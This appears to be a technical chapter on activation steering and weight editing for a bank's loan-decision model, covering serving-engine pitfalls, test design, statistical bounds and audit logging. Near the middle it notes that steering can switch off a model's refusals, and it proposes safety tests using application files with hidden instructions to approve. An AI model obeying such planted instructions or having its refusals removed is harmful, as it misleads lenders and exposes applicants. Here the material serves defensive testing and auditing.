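In a mixed batch, a plug-in has to apply each edit to the right tokens. vLLM-Lens, a UK government plug-in, looks up where each request begins and ends in the batch and steers only the tokens of the request being edited. When several GPUs share a layer, it applies the edit on all of them. If a plug-in got the request boundaries wrong, one customer's edit would change another customer's answer, but only when their requests shared a batch.

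vLLM also keeps the residual stream in two parts, which it adds together later. *VERS* (2026) explains that its hook, the piece of code that makes the edit, therefore works on the sum. For adding a vector, either part would do, apart from rounding. For a removal it matters. Suppose the parts are (0.5, 0.4) and (1.5, 0.6), which sum to (2, 1). Removing $v$ = (1, 0) from the first part alone leaves a total of (1.5, 1), and "approve" still wins. Every setting would show the edit as switched on. *VERS* used replay audits to confirm that its edits landed on the intended tokens, which is a good habit to copy.

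Another fault comes from CUDA graphs, which save time by letting an engine record a sequence of GPU operations once and replay it for each token. Ordinary hooks are Python functions, and a replay does not call them. By default, the vLLM Hook plug-in builds the edit into the recording. Its ordinary hooks run only in "eager" mode, where the engine launches each operation separately. An engineer who attaches a homemade hook without turning off the graphs may get no edit.

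Eager mode is slow. *OrigaMI* (2026) reports that steering one layer increased the average time between tokens by 154% in NNsight and 443% in TransformerLens, two research tools that always use eager mode. Steering built into the engine slows generation much less. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) steered all 28 layers of a small model in vLLM, which reduced throughput by 12.3% on short outputs and 6.5% on long ones.

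Switching modes or adding a hook may also move the engine off its batch-invariant kernels. A bank could check for this by adapting the timing method of Xu and colleagues, who steered with all-zero vectors so that the output would keep its length. The bank would install its plug-in with a zero vector and compare the logits with those from the plain engine. Adding zero leaves a number unchanged, so any difference must come from the plug-in and not from the edit.

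### Cached tokens and the wrong edit

Prefix caching can mix edited and unedited computation. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the engine looks up each cached block by a hash of its tokens, the previous block's hash, the identity of any LoRA add-on, hashes of any images, and an optional "salt". The listed inputs do not include steering vectors.

Suppose the bank tests the edit by running a loan file first without it and then with it. Because the tokens are the same, the second run can reuse the first run's cached activations for nearly the whole prompt, unless the plug-in prevents it. The edit then acts only on the last few prompt tokens and the answer. If the edited run comes first, the "unedited" run can reuse edited activations. The label could therefore depend on whether the engine cleared its cache between runs, and batch-invariant kernels would not prevent this.

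The bank can avoid this problem by deriving the salt from the edit's vector, layers, positions and strength. vLLM mixes the salt into the hash of the first block, and every later hash depends on the one before, so requests with different salts never share blocks. Requests with the same edit still share their cached instructions, and all others recompute them.

If the bank applies the edit only to generated tokens, the prompt's cached results are the same with or without it. But vLLM also caches full blocks of generated tokens. Suppose the bank steers the model while it picks a label, then turns steering off and asks for a letter to the applicant in the same conversation. The engine can reuse the cached results for the steered tokens, which then influence the letter through attention.

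Zhu and Zhu steered only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, sometimes just that one token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token. It also worked when the target was the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. Turning an edit off therefore doesn't end its influence on a conversation. A new salt forces the engine to recompute the stored results, but the steered words remain in the text and still affect what comes next. To get a clean answer, the bank should start a new conversation without those words.

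*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) relies on this persistence. Its method edits the KV cache only once, after the model has processed the prompt. One edit at a known point is easier to log than thousands of small ones, but the bank would still have to prevent other requests from using the altered cache.

### Steering that is itself random

Some steering methods draw random numbers of their own. Editing every token tends to make text less fluent, so Eshraghi and colleagues edit only a set share of tokens. Their earlier method chooses whether to edit each token independently, with a set probability. Their new one, CLABS, uses a feedback controller to adjust that probability according to how far the text has drifted from the target, but it still chooses at random.

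With such a method, greedy decoding can give different answers from run to run, even on a deterministic engine. If the coin selects 20% of tokens, two runs make the same choice on any one token with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and on ten tokens in a row only about 2% of the time. The bank would have to fix and record a seed for the steering as well as one for the sampling, and make sure that other requests in the batch can't draw from the same series of random numbers.

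Eshraghi and colleagues also describe a gate with no randomness, called CFP, which edits a token only when its activation scores below a threshold on the target direction. This gate suits the bank better, but if the engine's rounding varies with traffic, a score very close to the threshold can still land on either side.

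## Testing whether the edit holds across cases

A repeatable edit has the same effect every time the bank runs it on the same loan file, but on another file it may do nothing or push the label towards "approve". The bank therefore has to measure the edit over many files. It should choose its tests and pass marks before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to keep only the tests that the edit passes.

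### A test plan

The bank should compare the unedited and edited loan models, testing each with the usual prompt and with that prompt plus a sentence asking it to refer thin-credit files. All four combinations should process the same files, none of which were used to build or tune the edit.

| Question | Test files | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Does the edit reach its target? | Thin-credit files | Files labelled "refer" |
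| Does it ever backfire? | The same files | Files where "refer" lost ground to another label, and files that lost the label altogether |
| Does it carry over? | Reworded prompts, new loan products, other regions | The same counts, kept separate for each group |
| Does it spill over? | Files with long credit histories | Labels that changed |
| Does it damage other skills? | Income calculations, letters, requests the model should refuse | New errors and lost refusals |
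| Does it beat a plain prompt? | All of the above | Files that only the edit, or only the prompt, got right |

A pass mark might be that at least 98% of thin-credit files get "refer" and at most 1% of the other files change label.

### Files that move the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still shift a model's answers in the wrong direction on many individual inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured how often this happens in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions that each tested one behaviour. One set tested short-sightedness, with questions such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 after a week.

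For each behaviour, Braun ran 250 questions through the model twice, once with the answer matching the behaviour filled in and once with the opposite answer. The steering vector was the average difference between the two activations at layer 13. Braun then added this vector while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured how much the matching answer's logit rose relative to the opposite answer's.

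The average shift was in the intended direction, but the matching answer became less likely on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Braun also built vectors from six other styles of prompt, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, and none was clearly better. For the six behaviours that responded best, the average shift was between 2.12 and 3.15 logits, enough to multiply the odds of the matching answer by at least eight. Even for these behaviours, the matching answer became less likely on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions. If the bank's edit worked that well, between 95 and 225 of every 1,000 thin-credit files would become less likely to get "refer".

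In the toy loan model, adding (−1.2, 1.0) to the final activation raises "refer" by 1.8 logits relative to "approve" on every file, because only a fixed set of weights comes after the edit. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so 19 more layers transform the activation after an edit at layer 13, and the same edit can have different effects on different inputs.

A wrong-way move does not always change the label. If "refer" leads by three logits and the edit reduces that lead by one, the file still goes to an underwriter. The bank should count lost "refer" labels as failures and other wrong-way moves as warnings, since a similar file might have a smaller lead and lose the label.

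Collecting more examples is unlikely to solve the problem. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the same experiments, reports that with 200 or more examples, a fresh sample gives almost exactly the same vector. Steering still had the opposite of the intended effect on a third of the questions.

### Screening a direction before testing it

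Some directions look unpromising before anyone steers with them. Braun measured directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences used to compute it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

In the earlier example, the bank computed its vector (−1.2, 1.0) from two "refer" files and two "approve" files. The first pair of files gives a difference of (−1.1, 0.6), and the second gives (−1.3, 1.4). Their cosine similarities with the vector are 0.98 and 0.99, so both differences point in almost the same direction as the vector. If the differences had been (3, 1) and (−3, 1), they would mostly have cancelled out, leaving an average of (0, 1) that points in a very different direction from both.

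Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average shifts and fewer shifts in the wrong direction, and both relationships were statistically significant. For the behaviours that steered best, a typical individual difference was about twice as long as the final vector. For the worst, it was more than four times as long, because the individual differences had largely cancelled each other out. Braun concludes that a constant shift works only when the model represents the behaviour in roughly the same direction across inputs. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests on one model released in 2023.

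Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the work to six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 sets of questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^+) + \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

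The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector $\mu$. The denominator is the variance of the activations within each group, summed over both groups and all the numbers in the activation. For the four loan files, the squared length is 2.44 and the variances sum to 0.13, which gives a ratio of about 19. Two files per group are far too few to trust that figure, but the calculation is the same for larger groups.

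For each measure, the table gives the range of its correlations with steerability across the six models. Steerability is how steeply the average logit gap rises as the edit gets stronger.

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Distance between the groups compared with the spread inside them | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Directional agreement | Whether individual differences point the same way | 0.63 to 0.82 |
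| Manifold capacity | How easily a flat boundary separates the two groups | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many independent ways the differences vary | 0.16 to 0.39 |

The signal-to-noise ratio suits the bank better than directional agreement. Braun's questions came in natural pairs, each with two answers, but loan files do not. Directional agreement changes if someone pairs the files differently, while the signal-to-noise ratio requires only the two groups.

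Across all six models, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation (0.76 squared). That makes it useful for choosing between candidate layers or dropping a direction early. It cannot replace the test on thin-credit files, because Bhattarai and Alhanai predicted the average effect, not the share of inputs that move the wrong way.

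### The edit against a plain prompt

An instruction in the prompt is easy to add and anyone can read it, so an internal edit is worth building only if it works better. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with six kinds of steering on three open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Their tests covered instruction following, tool use, mathematical reasoning, shorter reasoning and recognising unsafe actions.

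For instruction following, the models had to obey one of five rules, such as writing in lowercase or avoiding commas. Cai and colleagues computed each direction from questions with and without the rule in the prompt. They then steered the model on new questions that did not mention the rule, while the prompted version received the rule in words.

| Model | No help | Prompt | Best steering method |
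|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 95.6% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% | 90.9% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.5% | 89.9% | 34.0% |

Steering worked best for lowercase text. When the rule was to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!", every steering method failed every time on all three models. A bank that needs an exact reason code next to each "refer" label should probably get it from the prompt or from ordinary software.

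The tool-use test is closer to the loan model's job. The model received a request and a list of tools, and had to call the right tool, ask for missing information, or hold back if no tool was suitable. If it correctly asked or held back, it then received the missing information or tool and had to make the right call.

On Qwen3-8B, a steering method based on principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) got 42.00% of first decisions right, compared with 40.50% for prompting. On the follow-up, steering scored 16.25% and prompting 24.50%. The first gap could be due to chance even if the test used all 3,109 available cases, but the second is too large to be due to chance. On the other two models, prompting did better on both measures.

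The loan model could fail in the same way. Suppose the edit correctly makes the model refer a thin-credit file to an underwriter, who adds two years of rent payments and runs the file again. If the edit keeps pushing the model towards "refer", the new evidence may make no difference. A test that checks only the first label would miss this.

Steering did beat prompting on some tests. In longer conversations with several tool calls, the best steering method led on all three models, but few conversations succeeded. Out of 600, steering succeeded in 63 and prompting in 57 on Qwen, 42 and 28 on Llama, and 7 and 6 on Gemma. On Qwen, steering also raised accuracy on 280 maths problems from 81.4% to 84.3%, while a prompt lowered it to 79.3%. At recognising unsafe actions, the best steering method beat prompting by one to two percentage points on Qwen and Gemma but lost by five on Llama. All scores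 on that test were close to or below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

Gains on one set of problems did not reliably carry over to another. Cai and colleagues computed the maths directions from one collection and tested the same settings on two competitions. With one method, Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 10% to 27% (from three to eight correct answers out of 30), while Llama's fell from 7% to 3% (from two to one). If the bank computes a direction from personal loans, it needs to test that direction separately on car loans.

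### When trained steering catches up

AxBench, an earlier benchmark from 2025, also found that prompting beats simple steering. It asks a model to include a given concept in its answers. A judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three things: including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, an answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 gets 1.0 overall, while its ordinary average is 1.5.

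*DIAL* (2026) lists AxBench scores for Gemma 2 9B. Prompting scored 1.049, while adding a difference of averages scored 0.322 and steering with a sparse autoencoder scored 0.191. DIAL is a steering method that trains a small network to choose the direction and size of the edit at every token, and it scored 1.059. On concepts held out from its training, DIAL and prompting were roughly level, at 1.036 and 1.060.

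Combining a prompt with DIAL worked better than using either alone, scoring 1.198 on the first set of concepts and 1.218 on the second. A separate test used checkable instructions, such as answering in a set format. On Gemma, a version of DIAL trained on broader instructions got 53.8% of prompts right by itself, compared with 72.8% for prompting alone and 76.9% for the two together. At the same strength, the combination beat prompting alone on five of six models.

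These results are the best argument for including the fourth version of the loan model, which has both the edit and the sentence. But DIAL is harder to explain than a fixed steering vector, which is one list of numbers. DIAL's network has 20.6 million parameters on Gemma and makes a different edit at each token.

### A perfect score on very few answers

Darm, Xie and Riccardi (2025), in *Inference-Time Intervention in Large Language Models for Reliable Requirement Verification*, come closer than most researchers to what vendors promise. They used Llama 3.1 8B to check whether a spacecraft design met a written requirement. The unedited model output "yes" far too often, and a wrong "yes" could be disastrous, whereas an engineer can catch a wrong "no".

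The researchers steered one to three attention heads, which move information between tokens, and tested the model on 40 requirements, 20 of which the designs met. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the 20 met requirements that the model found.

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 56% | 97% |
| Fine-tuned | 72% | 65% |
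| One head steered, single run | 93% | 25% |
| One head steered, majority of six runs | 100% | 7% |

The model's recall was 7% on 20 met requirements, so it gave only one or two correct "yes" answers. Perfect precision on so few answers is weak evidence. If each "yes" were only as likely to be right as the unedited model's, the model would still reach perfect precision 56% of the time with one answer and 31% of the time with two.

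In the more informative single-run result, the model gave about five correct "yes" answers and typically no more than one incorrect one, which was clearly better precision than either the unedited or the fine-tuned model achieved. The direction came from requirements for a moon base, but it also worked on a new design, the Hubble Space Telescope, which was the subject of half the test. However, Darm and colleagues compared the edit only with the unedited model and fine-tuning, so a prompt asking for stricter judgement might have done as well.

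They also found that a strong enough edit removed the variation between runs in two of the three set-ups they tried, even at higher temperatures. The model became more consistent by strongly favouring one answer, as with the large α in the two-token example, and here it said "no" to nearly everything. An edit that made the loan model refer every file would be perfectly repeatable and never approve a bad loan, but the underwriters would have to read every file. The bank should therefore report needless referrals alongside the ones it wanted.

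### Damage outside the target

An edit can have its intended effect and still harm something else. When Cai and colleagues steered Llama towards shorter reasoning, one method cut the length by 22.8% but lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. A prompt cut the length by 29.6% and lowered accuracy only to 47.2%. The two methods would look fairly similar in a test that measured only length.

The damage arises because directions overlap. If the second number in the toy activation also carried information about the applicant's age, adding (−1.2, 1.0) would change the model's reading of age by 1.0 on every file. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, put a number on this side effect:

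$$\text{damage} = (x-h)^\top \Sigma\,(x-h)$$

Here $h$ is the original activation and $x$ is the edited one. The matrix $\Sigma$ records which directions the model uses heavily on ordinary text. If one direction has a weight of 4 and another a weight of 1, moving one unit along the first counts as four times as much damage. The method, COAST, fixes the length of the edited activation and how closely it must align with the target direction. It then looks for the least damaging activation that meets both conditions.

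On one Qwen model, accuracy fell as the damage calculated with this formula rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Simple addition succeeded 30% to 40% of the time only when it reduced Gemma's performance on other tasks by 10% to 20%. At the same success rate, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher, and it added 0.9% to 4% overhead to running the model. Those are best cases, and the edits targeted the model's tendency to refuse requests, so the bank would have to check whether the benefit extends to loan labels. The bank could compute $\Sigma$ from its own files so that the formula protects the directions its work depends on.

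If steering can switch off a model's refusals, an edit made for another purpose might weaken them by accident. The bank should therefore repeat its safety tests with the edit on. For a loan model, these might include requests for another applicant's data and application files with hidden instructions to approve them.

### Weight edits under realistic tests

For years, researchers reported that weight edits to single facts succeeded about 96% of the time. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly, used six editing methods to insert the right answers one at a time, and asked the questions again. The average success rate was 38.5%.

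Most of the gap arose because earlier researchers had scored the answers using a method called teacher forcing. Suppose the bank edits its model so that the limit for automatic approvals is "twenty thousand euros", but the edited model still begins its answer with "thirty". The test software marks that word wrong, then gives the model the correct word, "twenty", before it predicts the next one. The model continues with "thousand euros" and scores two out of three.

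The older tests also cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. If the correct answer was "twenty thousand euros" and the model wrote "twenty thousand euros, or thirty thousand for existing customers", the software would keep only the first three words and give full marks. Yang, Sun and colleagues let the model write until it stopped and had another language model judge the whole answer.

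| Method | Older scoring | Realistic scoring | Realistic scoring, question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning of selected weights (FT-M) | 100% | 61% | 56% |
| ROME | 96% | 59% | 41% |
| MEMIT | 93% | 55% | 45% |
| MEND | 94% | 33% | 33% |
| WISE | 100% | 22% | 12% |
| GRACE | 98% | 1% | 9% |

WISE and GRACE, the newest of the six methods, often gave the right answer and then went on to give wrong ones. On Llama 3 8B, ROME did better, at 69% and 57%. A single edit had only small side effects on unrelated questions, so the bank could reasonably try updating one fact, such as the approval limit, as long as it tests the edit in free text and in several wordings.

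Repeated edits are much riskier. In the same study, the average success rate fell to about 10% after 1,000 consecutive edits. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) reports that after 10,000 edits, every existing method it tested also badly disturbed unrelated answers, especially in free text. Newer work has begun to adopt the stricter scoring. *CrispEdit* (2026), for example, applies it to 3,000 edits and also checks general ability on five benchmarks.

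Even those checks can miss damage that would matter to a lender. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) examines how a model chooses between an answer it remembers and a different answer in the text it is given. After 1,000 cautious edits to a Qwen model, its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, was unchanged to four decimal places. But when choosing between remembered and supplied answers, its error rate on the quarter of cases where it was most confident rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

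A loan model makes this kind of choice whenever a file contradicts something the model learned in training, such as typical pay in a profession. The bank can test for it with pairs of files that differ only in whether one document is reliable. The bank should also run a general exam, because in three of the five combinations of model and method in that study, 1,000 edits reduced MMLU scores to chance while the usual editing tests still showed no problem.

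### How many files are enough

Suppose the edited model labels 300 thin-credit files and gets all of them right. As in the acceptance test for repeatability, a clean result only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. With a true rate of $p$, $n$ independent files all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% bound is the $p$ that makes this 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

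For 300 files, $p$ is about 1%. The model may be perfect, but it may also fail on one thin-credit file in a hundred.

| Clean cases, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

One failure in 300 files raises the bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. With one failure, a bank needs about 47,000 files instead of 30,000 to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

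As with error rates, only files from a given group count toward that group's bound. If 30 of the 300 test files have thin credit histories, the bound for that group is 9.5%. Each region or loan product also needs its own count.

Repeating a prompt on the same file doesn't test whether the edit holds for other files. On a deterministic system, 300 runs of one file give the same result 300 times, so they count as a single case. If the system samples its labels, repeated runs show only how often that file's label varies.

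Rewordings fall in between. Suppose the bank writes 30 versions of each of 10 files, for 300 tests in all. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of tests by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of versions per file and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for versions of the same file. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the 300 tests give about as much information as 19 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 14%. Testing 300 different files would be far more informative, even with only one wording each.

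Comparing the edit with the prompt takes relatively few files, because both versions label the same ones and only the disagreements matter. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 1,000 files, and the edit is right on 40 of those and the prompt on 20. If the two were equally accurate, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. A split of 35 to 25 could easily be due to chance.

Each change to the edit also requires new test data. If the bank sees three failures, adjusts the edit's strength and finds that it now passes on the same 300 files, the bank has fitted the edit to those files. The 1% bound no longer holds, and the bank needs to test the edit on 300 new files.

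All these bounds assume that future files resemble the sample, so they don't cover a new kind of borrower or an applicant who writes a file to mislead the model. Even for ordinary files, a bank with 2,000 thin-credit applications a year would need fifteen years of them to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If failures must be that rare, the bank should block the wrong label with a fixed rule outside the model.

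## Recording the edit so that someone else can reconstruct it

If an engineer changes the edit's strength after the bank has tested it, the test results no longer apply to the model in use, and nobody could tell from the weights because they haven't changed. The bank therefore needs an edit record that describes each change fully enough for an outsider to rebuild it, and a decision log that shows which edit the software applied to each loan file.

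### A filled-in edit record

The invented record below describes the bank's edit to a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Real hashes are much longer than the four characters shown here.

| Item | Entry | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 14; hash of record 13 is 7c1e | To notice missing or altered records |
| Purpose | Label files with fewer than two credit accounts "refer" | To know what the edit should do |
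| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B, 16-bit; hash 9f3a | To load the same model |
| Tokenizer and prompt | Hashes 51d0 and c6e2 | To turn the same file into the same tokens |
| Vector | 4,096 numbers, length 1; hash b27e, taken before testing | To apply the same direction |
| Formula and strength | h′ = h + αv, with α = 1.5 | To apply the same amount of it |
| Place | Output of layer 14, last token of the prompt | To apply it at the same point |
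| Trigger | Every request from the loan service, no others | To know which decisions it affected |
| Source of the vector | 300 "refer" and 300 "approve" files, list hash e83c; code hash 4d19 | To rebuild the vector and look for bias, such as age |
| Software | Image hash 2ab4, covering vLLM, the plug-in and the kernels; batch-invariant mode on | To add numbers in the same order |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA H100, driver 580.95 | To round numbers in the same way |
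| Decoding | Greedy, so no seed | To pick the same token from the same logits |
| Tests | Thin-credit files: 300 of 300 "refer"; other files: 6 of 1,000 changed label; test set hash a05f | To repeat the tests |
| Approval | Head of model risk, 2 March 2026; too many thin-credit loans had defaulted | To know whom to ask, and about what |
| In use | From 3 March 2026, 09:00 UTC | To match decisions to the edit |
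| Rollback | Record 13, the unedited model; empty the cache | To undo the edit |

A bank that recorded only the hash of the weights would miss the other things that shape a deployed model's output. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) lists several, including hidden instructions, retrieved documents, activation edits, changes to the logits and the sampling settings. Camargo also proves that someone who sees only the outputs can't always tell which of these is responsible. A change to the logits can make the original model produce any set of token probabilities, provided the model already gives every token involved some chance of appearing, and a different model could produce the same probabilities with no change at all. An examiner therefore needs records from inside the system.

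The hash of the weights should be computed from the file the bank loads, which is often a compressed copy of the developer's release. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models. None recorded the compiler settings and hardware used for the compression. They then tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four collections that published their other inputs. Using only the published information, they matched one file exactly. After they added a compiler setting and the exact number format of each block of weights, they matched seven of the eight on one type of processor.

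The bank should also store the vector, even if it keeps the code and files that produced it. Liu and Tsai recomputed the calibration statistics behind one compressed model from the same text, and none of the 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the recomputed values changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. A steering vector is also an average over many examples, so a recomputed one could easily differ in its last digits.

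An edit's approval belongs in the same record as its technical settings. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage assistant recommends an unsuitable product. Investigators have to search through configuration files, test logs and emails to find out which version was running and who approved it. The paper proposes a single chronological log of technical changes and human decisions. A bank can then enforce rules on the log, such as requiring approval before any deployment.

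For most investigations, it is sensible to record only enough to understand what was running and what changed, rather than every low-level setting. But a bank that wants to replay its decisions exactly also needs a record of the kernels, the driver and the GPU model.

### A change of strength that nobody recorded

On 18 March, an engineer raises the strength from 1.5 to 2.0 in the plug-in's configuration file and tells nobody. The hashes of the weights, tokenizer and vector do not change. On 24 March, an applicant with a long credit history gets "refer", waits weeks for an underwriter, and complains in October.

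The toy model with two-number activations shows what the engineer did. Suppose her file's logits are 3.0 for "approve" and 1.0 for "refer" without the edit. The table compares her file with the thin-credit file from the first loan example, whose unedited logits are 2.5 and 1.0.

| File | Strength | "Approve" | "Refer" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history | 1.5 (recorded) | 1.66 | 1.38 | approve |
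| Long history | 2.0 (actual) | 1.21 | 1.51 | refer |
| Thin credit | 1.5 (recorded) | 1.16 | 1.38 | refer |
| Thin credit | 2.0 (actual) | 0.71 | 1.51 | refer |

An examiner who reruns her file with the settings in record 14 gets "approve", while the decision log has "refer". Something other than the recorded edit must have produced the logged label. If the examiner had picked the thin-credit file, the labels would have matched and only the logits would have revealed the change. The bank should therefore log the logits of the possible labels, which take up only a few bytes.

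The examiner can also work out the new strength. In the toy model, each unit of strength moves "refer" up by about 1.15 logits relative to "approve". Her file started with "approve" 2.0 ahead and ended with "refer" 0.30 ahead, a shift of 2.30, so the strength was 2.30 / 1.15 = 2.0. In a real model, later layers transform the edited activation, so the examiner would have to try different strengths until the logits matched. A changed prompt could shift the logits too, so the decision log also needs a hash of each complete input.

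A quicker method is to have the serving software log a hash of the edit settings it applied to each request. From 18 March, these hashes would no longer match record 14, so the bank could list every affected decision without rerunning any. The software has to take the settings from the request as it runs, because the plug-in from Ko and colleagues lets a request override the configuration file.

The engineer might try to hide the change by altering the strength in record 14 to 2.0. Ojewale and colleagues guard against this with a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the one before. Altering record 14 changes its hash, but record 15 still contains the old hash, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

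Someone with full control of a hash-chained log can alter record 14 and recompute every later hash, or delete the newest records, and still have a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues suggest strengthening the log with an external timestamping service. If the bank sends the latest hash to an outside party every day, the engineer can't alter or delete the records it covers without creating a mismatch with the outside copy. Proving that the server ran the settings it logged requires separate evidence.

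### Logging everything or logging a recipe

The bank could avoid replays by saving the model's activations as it processes each file. At 16 bits, each number takes two bytes:

- One activation or steering vector: 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or about 8 KB.
- One activation per layer for one token: 8,192 × 32 = 262,144 bytes, or about 262 KB.
- The same for 1,000 tokens: about 262 MB.

For 2,000 thin-credit applications a year, that comes to about 524 GB. The bank could afford the storage, but it would be keeping a large amount of sensitive data that few people could interpret. The log would also leave out most of the computation inside each layer.

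The alternative is to log only the input text, the edit record's number, the applied settings, the output and a few logits. For a file of 1,000 tokens, this takes roughly 5 KB, about 50,000 times less than the activations. An examiner who needs an activation can recompute it by rerunning the file.

The recipe works only if the rerun gives the same numbers. If the engineer had raised the strength from 1.5 to 1.51, the logit for "approve" would have fallen by about 0.009, which is close to a single rounding step in bfloat16 for numbers of that size. The examiner could not tell this change from ordinary variation on an engine whose results vary with traffic, but on a repeatable engine any difference means that the replay did not match the original run. Keeping logs small is therefore a large part of the reason to make inference repeatable.

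Repeatable inference also lets the bank store a hash of all the logits (32 bytes with a common hashing method) instead of the logits. But a hash shows only whether two sets of numbers are identical. If the replay runs on a newer GPU and one logit differs in its last digit, the hashes will be completely different. The bank should therefore also keep the logits of the labels, so that an examiner can see whether a mismatch is tiny or large.

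For an edit that acts on one token at one layer, the bank can compromise by saving the activation just before and just after the edit, which takes 16 KB per file, or about 33 MB a year for the thin-credit applications. Subtracting the first activation from the second leaves the edit's strength times its vector, so an examiner can read off the strength of 2.0, apart from rounding. This works even if the engine is not repeatable or the bank has scrapped the old GPU. Ko and colleagues' plug-in can capture activations as well as edit them, but the bank would have to check that it captures them both before and after the edit.

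### What changed, and why the answer changed

With record 14 and a matching replay, the bank can establish that it added a particular vector and that "refer" then overtook "approve", but not why the vector had that effect. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails provide traceability "but not causal explanation".

Suppose a vendor's log contains the entry "misconception feature reduced". The factual part is that the software lowered one of the numbers a sparse autoencoder computes from an activation. The vendor can record this change precisely by giving the autoencoder's hash, the feature's index, and its old and new values. The label "misconception" is an interpretation of what the number measures, and it needs separate evidence.

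One reason for caution is that an autoencoder's features depend partly on its random starting weights, which are set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the seed. Only 30% of the features in one autoencoder had a close match in another for Llama 3 8B, and 42% did for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Some unmatched features still had convincing descriptions. One seemed to respond to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its nearest counterpart in the other autoencoder responded to characters inside longer words.

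In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more agreement among 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The higher figure may be partly due to their smaller autoencoders, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger ones share fewer features. Gerasimov and colleagues also used a looser definition of a match. Even after training on 10 billion tokens, about 8% of features were still unstable.

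As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. They also mattered less to the model's predictions than the stable ones. A vendor can therefore make its label more credible by training several autoencoders and using only features that recur.

A plausible description of a feature is much weaker evidence. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, even though the model had learned nothing. Few of those features recurred across seeds.

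An edit can also change an answer without touching the information named in its label. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, chose 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons changed almost nothing. But when Yavuz gave the chosen neurons the values they took on other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so there was no sign that they held information about any particular city. A vendor who logged this edit as "capital-city knowledge removed" would be claiming more than the evidence supports. The bank could check its own edit the same way, by copying in activations from other loan files.

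Even a group of neurons that seems specific to a question may not be the only group that could have changed the answer. Yavuz also took questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and chose 12 neurons for each. Across three models, editing the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so these proportions may not hold for larger ones. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports a similar result for circuits, which are groups of connected components in a network. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

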